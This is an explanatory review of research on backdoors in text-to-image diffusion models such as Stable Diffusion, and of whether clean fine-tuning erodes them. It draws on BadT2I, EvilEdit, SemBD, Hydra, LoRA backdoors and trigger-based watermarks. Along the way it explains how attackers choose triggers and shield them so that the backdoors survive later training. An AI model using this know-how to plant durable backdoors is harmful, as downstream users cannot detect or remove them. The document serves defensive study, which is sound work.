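# Does Longer Fine-Tuning Remove Backdoors from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models, and at What Cost?

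## How a text-to-image model is backdoored and what clean fine-tuning does

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into the model. It appears only when the prompt contains a particular word, character or phrase, called the trigger. The output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce is called the target. On every other prompt, the model behaves as its users expect.

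Suppose a small design studio downloads an image model from a public site, and someone there suspects it has a hidden trigger but doesn't know what the trigger might be. The studio has a graphics card and was already planning to train the model further on its own ordinary captioned pictures. Would that training also remove any backdoor? How long would it have to run, and would it cost the studio more than the attack cost the attacker?

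People in the studio's position rarely see how a model was made. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. The model with the most recorded derivatives was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev. About a third of the models had no model card, the page where a developer describes a model's training and uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all kinds of models, those with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. The audits reviewed in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found no consistent tracking of versions or lineage. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that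 people who download a modified and reshared checkpoint (a saved set of weights) typically cannot verify it.

### The parts of the model

Much of the published work on these backdoors uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Both follow the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An image autoencoder compresses a picture $x$ into a much smaller grid of numbers $z$, the latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture, so the heaviest computation happens on the small grid. A text encoder turns the prompt into $c$, a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. The denoiser, a U-Net, generates the latent, and its cross-attention layers let the encoded prompt steer the result.

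To train the denoiser, the training program takes a captioned picture, compresses it to $z$, picks a denoising step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows, so that at high $t$ the latent is almost pure noise. The denoiser then predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction:

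$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, with weights $\theta$. It takes the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded prompt $c$. The squared double bars sum the squared differences over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures, captions, draws of noise and denoising steps. Each training step moves $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers $L$. To generate a picture, a sampler starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, repeats this tens of times and passes the final latent to the autoencoder.

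The prompt enters through cross-attention, which computes

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,c,\quad V = W_V\,c,\qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the half-finished picture, the three $W$ matrices are weights that the network learns, and $d$ is the width of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Each location in the picture compares its own row of $Q$ with the rows of $K$, which belong to the words. The softmax turns those matches into proportions, and the location receives a blend of the rows of $V$ in those proportions. In Stable Diffusion 1.x the prompt has no other way into the picture. Anyone who wants to change what a word draws therefore has to alter $c$ before it gets there, or $W_K$ and $W_V$ themselves, or what the rest of the denoiser does with the result.

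Samplers usually run the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then multiply the difference between the two predictions by a guidance scale larger than 1. This also amplifies any contribution from a trigger in the prompt.

### A second mapping behind the trigger

A backdoored model holds two mappings from prompts to pictures. In slightly simplified notation, Wang and colleagues write them as

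$$G(x \mid p_{\text{trig}}) \approx G(x \mid p_{\text{target}}), \qquad G(x \mid p) \approx G^{*}(x \mid p)$$

$G(x \mid p)$ is the distribution of pictures $x$ that the backdoored model produces for a prompt $p$, and $G^{*}$ is the corresponding distribution for a clean model. When the prompt contains the trigger, the backdoored model draws as though the user had asked for the target. Otherwise, $G$ matches $G^{*}$. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks, expresses published attacks as special cases of one training objective, which penalises the model for missing the target on triggered prompts and for departing from a clean copy on ordinary prompts.

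Clean fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor because it trains the model only on ordinary prompts, which the backdoored model already handles well. No training example corrects the model's response to triggered prompts, so if that response weakens, this is a side effect of weight changes made for other reasons.

Backdoored models also distinguish triggers from ordinary words less sharply than the formulas imply. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) searched the vocabulary of backdoored models for words that activate the backdoor, and found that most fragments of a trigger, and most words that the text encoder represents similarly to it, could also produce the target.

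A backdoor can sit in any part of the model that the prompt's influence passes through. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), one of the earliest attacks on text-to-image models, alters only the text encoder. Given a triggered prompt, the altered encoder outputs nearly the same numbers as it would for the target, and the unmodified denoiser draws the target from them. Other attacks change only cross-attention. According to Wang and colleagues, EvilEdit rewrites the cross-attention projection matrices with a direct formula and no training data. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a selective change into the same layers. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvilEdit changes about 19 million parameters, compared with 860 million for an attack such as BadT2I, which fine-tunes the whole denoiser.

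The remaining place is a file that users add to the model themselves. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way of fine-tuning that *LoRA* proposed for large language models and that image-model users have since adopted. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small, typically 4 to 16. A cross-attention matrix of 320 by 768 has 245,760 entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 8,704 between them. Hugging Face's *LoRA* page gives a couple of hundred megabytes as the usual size of such a file, which makes it easy to share, and Liu and Zhang report that more than 70 per cent of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints that Hugging Face examined in June 2026 were LoRA-based.

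Lyu and colleagues showed that a LoRA can carry a backdoor by itself, though standard training on poisoned pictures did not reliably create one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a LoRA trained that way produced the target for only 5.4 per cent of triggered prompts, apparently because it had too few parameters to hold two conflicting meanings for similar phrases. Their modified training raised the figure to 99.8 per cent. They also report that sharing sites generally have no dedicated check for backdoors in LoRA files. A user who suspects a separate LoRA can stop loading it, but not if an earlier uploader has already merged it into the base weights.

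Backdoors vary in their targets as well as their locations. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced BadT2I, used a 128-by-128-pixel patch in the corner of the image, an object swap that turns dogs into cats, and a change of style, for instance to a black-and-white photograph. Lin and colleagues also list a fixed image that replaces the whole output and an extra object added to the scene. Real attackers could choose more harmful targets. Lyu and colleagues mention advertising, political propaganda and extremist material, and Wang and colleagues describe a stop sign that comes out looking like a speed-limit sign, in images that may later be used to train another system.

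### Further training on clean pictures

Clean fine-tuning means further training on ordinary captioned pictures that contain neither the trigger nor the target. It normally uses the noise-prediction loss above. Experiments differ in a handful of settings, and two that both report "fine-tuning" may have little else in common.

Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, which covers a software library for image models, gives an example command for full fine-tuning that reasonably represents what an ordinary user does. The command sets 15,000 training steps, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of one image. It adds up the gradients of four batches before each update, so each training step uses four images. Hugging Face's LoRA example has the same number of steps and the same batch size, but its learning rate is ten times higher, at 0.0001.

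The number of images drawn in training is the number of steps times the number of images per step, in this case 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The number of distinct images can be much smaller, because the program goes back to the start of the dataset whenever it runs out. For their object-swap attack, Zhai and colleagues trained for 8,000 steps with a batch size of 16, which draws 128,000 images, but their dataset had only 500 captioned pictures, so each came up about 256 times. A run over 128,000 different pictures would take the same number of steps and the same amount of computation, and would expose the model to a far wider range of prompts. The same arithmetic applies to clean fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from the step count alone which kind of run a report describes.

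How much fine-tuning changes a model depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps. With commonly used optimisers, each step moves a weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so 10,000 steps at 0.000001 can leave the model closer to its starting point than 1,000 steps at 0.0001.

The effect of clean fine-tuning also depends on which weights it trains. Zhai and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for Stable Diffusion, in which the text encoder and autoencoder are pre-trained and only the denoiser learns. The weights of a backdoored text encoder then stay the same however long training lasts, and the backdoor can fade only if the denoiser learns to respond differently to the encoder's output. Clean fine-tuning with LoRA similarly leaves any backdoor in the original weights intact and adds a correction on top, so detaching the LoRA restores the backdoor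 at full strength.

### Measuring what is left

Researchers track the backdoor with one of two measures, and the model's ordinary quality with another. One backdoor measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts that yield the target. To judge the pictures, Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each kind of backdoor, while Lyu and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The starting ASR matters when interpreting a later fall. Before any attempt at removal, Zhai and colleagues reached an ASR of up to 98.8 per cent with the corner patch but no more than 73 per cent with a swapped object.

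Patch backdoors can also be measured by the patch error, the mean squared error (MSE) between the attacker's patch and the same region of the generated picture. Unlike the ASR, the patch error is low when the backdoor works and rises as the backdoor fades.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of reference pictures, using features from an image-recognition network. A lower score is better. Researchers compute it on ordinary prompts, so it measures whether fine-tuning has damaged the model but can miss a backdoor. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 12.97, and their eight backdoored versions scored between 12.75 and 13.44.

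### Watermarks that work by trigger

Some owners plant backdoors in their own models. A 2023 paper, *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gives the example of a company that publishes a model free for non-commercial use and trains it to draw the company logo whenever the prompt contains a secret token. If a competitor later sells the model as its own, the company can enter the token and show the logo as evidence of ownership. The idea goes back at least to *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength: Watermarking Deep Neural Networks by Backdooring* (2018).

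*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes trigger-based watermarking. The owner chooses a secret trigger and a rule for inserting it into prompts, then trains the model to produce ordinary pictures from ordinary prompts and pictures with a verifiable mark from triggered prompts. These two training goals match the two conditions of Wang and colleagues. The scheme adds a test for checking a suspect model, in which the owner generates triggered pictures and gets a yes or no result. A trigger-based watermark differs from a backdoor in who planted it and why, which the weights don't record. An experiment on whether a watermark survives fine-tuning therefore also tests whether a backdoor does, although the owner wants the hidden behaviour to last and the studio wants to remove it.

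Watermark and backdoor experiments are not fully interchangeable. Owners often design watermarks to survive fine-tuning, while an attacker may not have designed a backdoor to do so. Some watermarks are even meant to break. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) uses the same trigger mechanism for a "fragile" watermark, which should break when somebody tampers with the model. Watermark tests can also be more sensitive than the human eye. SleeperMark, one of the two schemes that Qi and colleagues examined, hides a string of bits in the picture for a decoder to recover, so an owner might still detect a mark too faint to be useful to an attacker who needs a visible target.

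Qi and colleagues also found that random changes to SleeperMark's weights had to reach a magnitude of 0.009 before verification dropped noticeably, whereas a change of 0.0003 in the most damaging direction was enough. The direction of a weight change can evidently matter far more than its size, and clean fine-tuning does not target the watermark. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a text-to-image model trained to produce a fixed picture in response to a rare token. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photographs, the token still produced the watermark picture, somewhat altered.

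## The view that longer clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Much of the evidence that backdoors survive clean fine-tuning comes from the researchers who designed the attacks. They often include a short durability test, in which they train the backdoored model further on ordinary pictures, as a customer might, and then try the trigger again. In three such tests on Stable Diffusion, the trigger still worked. There is also a general argument for expecting backdoors to survive, which the studio with the suspicious download can follow without knowing the trigger.

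### The argument from what the data exercise

The argument starts from the fact that each training step reduces only the errors on the captioned pictures in its batch. If a model draws accordions badly and no caption mentions an accordion, that mistake will not raise the loss in any of 10,000 training steps.

The next premise is that clean captions do not contain the trigger. How safe this premise is depends on which trigger the attacker chooses. By default, Zhai and colleagues used a zero-width space, which the text encoder registers but a reader cannot see. Few people would type one into a caption on purpose. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the phrase "beautiful cat", which a caption writer could easily produce by accident. The expected number of accidental encounters is the number of images drawn multiplied by the share of captions that contain the trigger. A run that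 draws 160,000 images will include, on average, 0.16 captions with a one-in-a-million trigger, or 16 with a one-in-ten-thousand trigger.

The last premise is that the backdoored model already behaves correctly on the prompts in the clean data. Attackers work to make this true. In the attack by Zhai and colleagues, half the weight in the loss keeps the model close to a frozen clean copy on ordinary captions. The EvilEdit attack protects the individual words "beautiful" and "cat", so that the model still draws each correctly and only the full phrase "beautiful cat" triggers the backdoor. Fine-tuning on a clean dataset full of cats therefore has no error to correct.

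A clean model and a backdoored model that make the same noise predictions for every ordinary caption have the same loss on clean data. Clean fine-tuning is guided only by that loss, so it doesn't push the backdoored model toward the clean one. Training longer adds more ordinary examples but still no triggered ones, so on this view the studio could train for a week and be no better off than after an hour.

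### The objection that all prompts share the same weights

The argument shows that clean fine-tuning does not target the backdoor, but fine-tuning may still damage it by accident. Triggered and clean prompts share the same weights. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply the encoded vector of every word, including the trigger, and the rest of the denoiser handles every image. These weights keep changing during fine-tuning because the denoiser cannot predict random noise perfectly, so even a well-trained model gets a nonzero gradient from each batch. An unfamiliar kind of dataset moves the weights further, and any of this movement can change what the trigger does.

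Zhai and colleagues provide direct evidence that training on some prompts changes the response to others. They trained a backdoor that turns dogs into cats when the trigger is present. When they entered a triggered prompt about a puppy, a word absent from the backdoor training, the model drew a kitten. They also tried the ordinary phrase "I love diffusion" as the trigger for a patch. At first, prompts with only some of those words produced the patch too. To stop this, they had to add training examples that contained fragments of the phrase, or the whole phrase in the wrong place, and taught the model to behave normally on them.

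Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) measured how such overlap affects an attack in *VillanDiffusion*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA, leaving the text encoder frozen, until the model drew a fixed target picture whenever a caption ended with the trigger. They repeated this for ten triggers and computed, for each, how similar the text encoder's output was for the same caption with and without the trigger. As the similarity rose, the model stopped distinguishing the two captions and drew the target about equally often for both. The word "anonymous" worked well as a trigger on captioned celebrity faces and badly on captioned Pokémon pictures, where adding it changed the encoded caption less. How isolated a trigger is therefore depends partly on the other captions.

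If overlap lets the backdoor affect ordinary prompts during the attack, it should also let later ordinary training affect the backdoor. A linear model of forgetting can estimate the size of this effect from the overlap. Tests of the Hydra attack, which plants several backdoors in one model, are a reason not to take the argument too literally. Wang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning gradually weakened those backdoors, though it did not erase them at once, and that LoRA weakened them less than full fine-tuning did.

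### The BadT2I persistence test

In an early test in 2023, Zhai and colleagues trained a patch backdoor into Stable Diffusion 1.4. A trigger at the start of the caption was meant to make the model put a small landscape picture in the upper left corner of the image. They trained the backdoor for 4,000 steps, about twice as long as it needed, since the patch backdoor had stopped improving after about 2,000 steps in their other experiments.

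They then fine-tuned the backdoored model on captioned pictures from LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+, a subset of a very large collection of image-text pairs. They did so in three ways:

- with ordinary captions, to imitate a user who knows nothing about the backdoor;
- with the trigger inserted at a random position in some of the captions;
- with the trigger inserted at the start of some of the captions, where the attack had put it.

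They tried inserting the trigger into captions with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and left the pictures clean. Captions with the trigger were now paired with pictures that lacked the patch, so the loss penalized the model whenever it drew the patch.

With ordinary captions, the patch error was still only 0.068 after 10,000 steps, two and a half times as long as the backdoor training. The error rose gradually with the trigger at random positions, but with the trigger at the start, it rose quickly to the level of a clean model and stayed there.

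The contrast between these runs supports the argument better than the figure of 0.068 does. The runs used the same starting model and pictures but differed in whether and where the captions contained the trigger. The backdoor disappeared quickly when the fine-tuning data directly activated it and persisted when they did not, as expected from the premises.

The runs with randomly placed triggers are harder to interpret. A text encoder represents the same character differently at the start of a caption and in the middle, so most of these examples came close to the trigger condition without matching it. Some may have matched it by chance. A ten-word caption has eleven places to insert a character, so if the start was allowed, about 9 per cent of insertions would have landed there. At an insertion probability of 0.5, that is between 4 and 5 per cent of all captions. The gradual fading could come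 from these few exact matches, the near misses, or both. If near misses caused much of it, the result also supports the shared-weights objection, because training on one kind of prompt would have weakened the response to another.

The figure of 0.068 could mean several things, because it is an average over pictures generated from many captions (1,000 in the researchers' standard measurement). If, to use invented numbers, an intact patch had an error of 0.02 and a picture with no patch had an error of 0.20, an average of 0.068 could mean that every patch had become a little blurred, or that 27 per cent of the pictures had lost the patch and the rest had kept it intact. Both users and attackers would notice the difference. An attack success rate measured after fine-tuning would have distinguished the two cases, but Zhai and colleagues did not report one.

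The set-up also favoured the backdoor's survival in some ways. The clean pictures came from the same collection used to plant the backdoor. During planting, the researchers had kept the model close to its clean copy on captions from that collection, so fine-tuning had little to correct at the start. Fine-tuning on a studio's own catalogue of furniture photographs would move the weights further. The paper gives no learning rate or batch size for the fine-tuning, and without them the step count is not enough to tell how far the weights moved.

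The backdoor was also of the strongest type in the paper. Backdoors that changed the style or swapped objects produced their targets less reliably and took four times as many steps to learn. The researchers did not test whether those weaker backdoors persist as well.

### Backdoors in the cross-attention layers

Two later tests concern backdoors in the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The more recent comes from *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper. The trigger for its attack, SemBD, is the meaning of the prompt, a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, rather than a fixed word. In one example, any sentence meaning that a cat in a yard chased a butterfly makes the model draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. The attack trains on eleven wordings of the trigger sentence, and the researchers had GPT-4 write 100 new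 ones for the evaluation.

The reason one backdoor can respond to so many wordings also bears on whether clean captions could reach it. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the encoded forms of two prompts, and suppose that the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\lVert W_K c - W_K c' \rVert_F \le \varepsilon\,\lVert W_K \rVert_F$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same bound holds for $W_V$. Prompts with nearly the same meaning have nearly the same encoding, so the cross-attention layers treat them nearly alike, and an edit made for one carries over to the others. By the same reasoning, a clean caption that happens to describe a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden would exercise the backdoor, and fine-tuning on it would correct the response. The attack guards against anything short of that. During the attack, the researchers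 also train on fragments of the trigger sentence and require the model to treat them as a clean model would. Ordinary captions about cats or about gardens then produce no error.

SemBD had an ASR of 100 per cent before any fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a public dataset of captioned Pokémon pictures, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. In both runs the ASR stayed above 90 per cent throughout, and the triggered pictures matched the description of the target only slightly less well than before. Chou and colleagues, who used the same dataset for their own attack, report that it has 833 images. The SemBD paper does not give the number of steps or the learning rate.

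*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* attributes the result to the attack embedding the backdoor deep in the model, in its representation of meaning. The researchers cannot confirm that explanation because they put no other attack through the same fine-tuning. A simpler explanation is the choice of data. Captions of 833 Pokémon pictures are unlikely to describe anything close to a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, so the premise that clean captions miss the trigger probably held almost perfectly. The researchers repeated the attack with six random seeds and got an average ASR of 99.95 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they did not repeat the fine-tuning.

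EvilEdit happens to provide the comparison missing from the SemBD test. It alters the same two sets of matrices, and Wang, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the result on the same Pokémon captions, again with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. But its trigger is a fixed phrase with no special protection for paraphrases. They normally measure ASR by prompting the model for 1,000 photos of a "beautiful cat" and counting how many an image classifier recognises as the target, a zebra. The ASR was 100 per cent before fine-tuning and still high afterwards. A phrase trigger also survived well in these layers, which weakens the case that SemBD is durable because its trigger is based on meaning.

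The EvilEdit paper is inconsistent about how high the ASR remained and after how many steps. Its introduction reports an ASR of up to 90 per cent after 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning, while its robustness section reports up to 80 per cent after the same number. The accompanying plot, however, runs to 15,000 steps. The researchers report using the default settings of the Diffusers library, whose example command runs for 15,000 steps, so 1,500 may well be a typo for 15,000.

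The number of steps matters a good deal for a dataset of 833 pictures. If the researchers ran the example command for full fine-tuning unchanged, each step used four images, so 1,500 steps would show the model each picture about 7 times, and 15,000 steps about 72 times. The shorter run is a light customisation, while the longer one is a serious attempt at extended training, although on a very narrow range of prompts.

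### Attacks without a direct test

Other attacks have not had a comparable test. The clearest theoretical case for persistence is a backdoor in the text encoder, such as the one in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Clean fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so a triggered prompt still reaches the denoiser looking like an ordinary prompt for the target. To stop the backdoor from working, the denoiser would have to lose the ability to draw the target from ordinary prompts too. If the clean dataset included accurately captioned pictures of the target, fine-tuning would make the triggered pictures better. The shared-weights objection has little force here, because the backdoored weights do not change. However, because the backdoor is confined to the encoder, the studio can easily remove it by replacing the encoder with an original copy from a trusted source.

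In the main text of their paper, Chou and colleagues tested a different defence on image generators that don't use text prompts. It limits the size of the values in the partly denoised image at each step. With most samplers, the backdoor survived and ordinary images got worse. For scale, their text-to-image attack trained a LoRA for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. That is five times as many steps as the longest clean run by Zhai and colleagues, although with only one image per step.

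Lyu and colleagues did not test clean fine-tuning of their backdoored LoRA files either. In their closest experiment, they loaded several of these files into Stable Diffusion 1.5 at once, as users often do with ordinary LoRAs, which adds their weight changes together. For backdoors that replace an object, the ASR fell from 99.8 per cent with one file to 96.8 with two, 94.5 with three and 91.6 with four. For backdoors hidden in artistic styles, it fell from 81.4 to 65.5 per cent.

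Weight changes made for other purposes can evidently weaken a backdoor, but in this experiment they also damaged ordinary pictures. With four files loaded, the score for how well ordinary pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.2 to 27.3 for the object files and from 30.6 to 23.4 for the style files. These are drops of 13 and 24 per cent, compared with 8 and 20 per cent for the backdoor. Every file carried its own backdoor, so the experiment is only a rough analogy for clean training. Still, a studio that tried to weaken a backdoor by adding unrelated changes could find that its ordinary pictures deteriorate first.

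### The length and settings of the tests

The three tests of clean fine-tuning differ in nearly every setting that matters.

| Test | Model | Backdoor | Clean fine-tuning | Learning rate | Data | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Invisible character adds a corner patch | 10,000 steps | Not stated | LAION-Aesthetics v2 5+ | Patch error 0.068 |
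| Wang, Guo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | "Beautiful cat" draws a zebra | Full and LoRA; 1,500 steps in the text, 15,000 on the plot | Diffusers defaults | 833 Pokémon pictures | ASR up to 80 or 90 per cent, from 100 |
| *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | A described scene draws a different scene | Full and LoRA; steps not stated | Not stated | 833 Pokémon pictures | ASR above 90 per cent, from 100 |

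Two of the three papers used the same small dataset, and the third used the dataset used to plant the backdoor. None fine-tuned on a large, varied set of images that was new to the model, which is where the shared-weights objection predicts the most damage. The EvilEdit test used a single default learning rate for each method, and the other two papers do not state theirs. None reports what happens when the rate is raised tenfold. The papers also describe no repeated fine-tuning runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

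None of the researchers continued fine-tuning until the trigger stopped working. They wanted to show that a backdoor survives the kind of fine-tuning a customer would do, and a fixed number of steps is enough for that. Their tests therefore don't provide even a rough estimate of how long removal takes.

The EvilEdit figures show how wide the resulting uncertainty is. If the ASR took 15,000 steps to fall from 100 to 80 per cent and kept falling at the same pace, it would reach zero after 75,000 steps. If the same fall took 1,500 steps, the ASR would reach zero after 7,500, which is half the length of the standard Diffusers example and well within what a small studio might run. The pace may not be steady, however. The decline could flatten out with most of the backdoor intact, or speed up once the association between trigger and target begins to fail.

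## The view that fine-tuning gradually wears the backdoor away

Researchers who tested a backdoor at intervals during later fine-tuning often saw it weaken, and in a few runs it disappeared. If that pattern is general, the studio mainly needs to keep training on its own pictures. Each step would weaken the backdoor a little more, even if the studio doesn't know the trigger.

### The case from shared weights

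Ordinary and triggered prompts pass through the same weights, and a simplified model turns that fact into a prediction about speed. Suppose that the denoiser's output is a weighted sum, $x \cdot \theta$, where $x$ is a list of features that the network extracts from the noisy latent and the prompt. Take a clean model and a backdoored one, and put both through the same fine-tuning on the same clean data. Let $d_0$ be the difference between their weights at the start. With plain gradient descent on a squared error, the difference after $n$ training steps is

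$$d_n = (I - \eta\Sigma)^n\, d_0$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate (with constant factors folded in), $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^{T}$ over the clean data. If a triggered prompt has features $x_{\text{trig}}$, the part of its output that comes from the backdoor is

$$x_{\text{trig}} \cdot d_n = \sum_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^n\,(x_{\text{trig}} \cdot v_i)(v_i \cdot d_0)$$

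The vectors $v_i$ are directions in the space of weights (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$), and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the clean data exercise each direction. Every term with a positive $\lambda_i$ shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. In an invented example where $\eta\lambda_i$ is 0.0001, that part of the backdoor halves in about 6,900 steps and falls to 1 per cent after about 46,000. Any part of the backdoor for which $\lambda_i$ is zero never shrinks.

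An attacker who trains the backdoored model to match a clean one on ordinary prompts in effect pushes $d_0$ into directions that ordinary prompts do not exercise. But the attacker can only use the prompts at hand, and the studio's pictures will differ from them. The studio's training therefore probably reaches some of the backdoor's directions, and a longer run on more varied pictures should reach more.

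Real denoisers are also nonlinear. In the simplified model, the studio's new task doesn't affect the backdoor, because both models learn it equally and it cancels out of the difference between them. In a real network, learning a new style changes the features, including those of the triggered prompt, which disturbs the backdoor further. The strongest argument for gradual erosion therefore combines direct overlap with this indirect drift, but neither guarantees that the backdoor will decline to zero.

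### Hydra and the crowding of backdoors

The clearest evidence that backdoors disturb one another through shared weights comes from the experiments on Hydra. Wang and colleagues had eight simulated attackers modify Stable Diffusion 1.5 in turn, each starting from the previous attacker's model. Together they planted between 50 and 500 backdoors, each making a trigger turn one concept into another. When all eight used EvilEdit, human judges found the target in 78.3 per cent of triggered pictures with 50 backdoors and 25.8 per cent with 500. The edits also worsened ordinary pictures, raising FID from 18.7 for the clean model to 40.1 with 50 backdoors and 80.9 with 500.

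Hydra reduces this interference by choosing triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible and by training the text encoder as well as the denoiser. It also trains on unaltered pictures whose captions contain the trigger but not its assigned concept, so that the trigger has no effect without that concept. With 500 backdoors, its ASR was still 97.5 per cent.

As the researchers fine-tuned the Hydra model for more steps, the attack success rate (ASR) fell, though less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts that yield the right picture, stayed relatively stable. This combination supports the gradual erosion view, because if both measures had fallen, training could simply have been damaging the whole model.

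Wang and colleagues conclude instead from the same curves that Hydra shows substantial persistence. Both readings are fair. The curves establish the direction of change, but the studio cannot use the pace in these runs to decide how long to train, because the researchers do not state the downstream dataset or the learning rate. They also do not specify whether full fine-tuning included the text encoder, which holds part of the backdoor.

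A separate experiment tested how well a backdoor withstands other attacks. The researchers divided 50 pairs of concepts among six methods, so that each planted eight or nine, and applied the methods one after another. The six were Hydra, *Rickrolling the Artist*, VillanDiffusion, EvilEdit, BAGM and Nightshade.

| Position of Hydra | Later attacks | ASR, human-judged | Clean accuracy, human-judged |
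|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra alone | 0 | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Last of six | 0 | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Fourth of six | 2 | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| First of six | 5 | 89.2% | 91.3% |

Hydra's ASR fell by roughly 2 percentage points with each later attack. If every further attack removed the same proportion, it would take more than a hundred to bring the ASR down to 10 per cent. Ordinary pictures would get worse long before that, since clean accuracy had already dropped by 7 points after five attacks. The human judgements cover 100 pictures per model, so the standard error is about 3 points at this level. The fall from 98.8 to 89.2 per cent is therefore probably real, but the gaps between neighbouring rows could be chance. The ASR of the other methods often fell much more when they were applied first.

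These later modifications were attacks with their own triggers and targets, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures. It does show that a backdoor can survive a lot of interference when its designer has planned for it.

### Watermarks that disappear

Model owners have more reason than attackers to check whether a trigger survives many training steps, since a watermark that fades is useless in an ownership dispute. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who did not design EvilEdit or Hydra, watermarked Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three ways and fine-tuned each version for several common purposes.

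The first watermark, which they call WatermarkDM, comes from *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, in which a rare trigger makes the model draw one fixed picture. AquaLoRA (2024) hides a 48-bit message in every picture and uses no trigger. SleeperMark also hides 48 bits, but only when the prompt starts with a trigger, and the triggered picture looks almost the same as usual.

They measured the share of 5,000 pictures in which the owner would detect the mark, using a threshold that fewer than one unmarked picture in a million would pass. For a 48-bit message, the chance that an unmarked picture matches more than $k$ bits is

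$$\text{FPR}(k) = \sum_{i=k+1}^{48} \binom{48}{i}\frac{1}{2^{48}}$$

which first drops below one in a million at $k = 40$. A picture therefore counts as marked if at least 41 of its 48 bits are right, whereas guessing would get 24 right on average. For WatermarkDM, the researchers set an equally strict threshold on how closely the picture resembles the watermark picture.

| Fine-tuning | Steps | WatermarkDM | AquaLoRA | SleeperMark |
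|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| LoRA, rank 20 | 20 | 87.5% | 81.8% | 99.9% |
| | 200 | 74.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |
| LoRA, rank 640 | 20 | 85.2% | 84.6% | 99.9% |
| | 200 | 13.8% | 0% | 99.7% |
| | 2,000 | 0% | 0% | 98.0% |
| DreamBooth | 200 | 88.9% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| | 400 | 46.8% | 0.5% | 98.7% |
| | 600 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| | 800 | 23.2% | 0.1% | 96.9% |
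| | 1,000 | 21.0% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| ControlNet | 30 | 88.0% | 23.4% | 99.8% |
| | 200 | 69.1% | 0% | 98.3% |
| | 500 | 6.7% | 0% | 97.9% |
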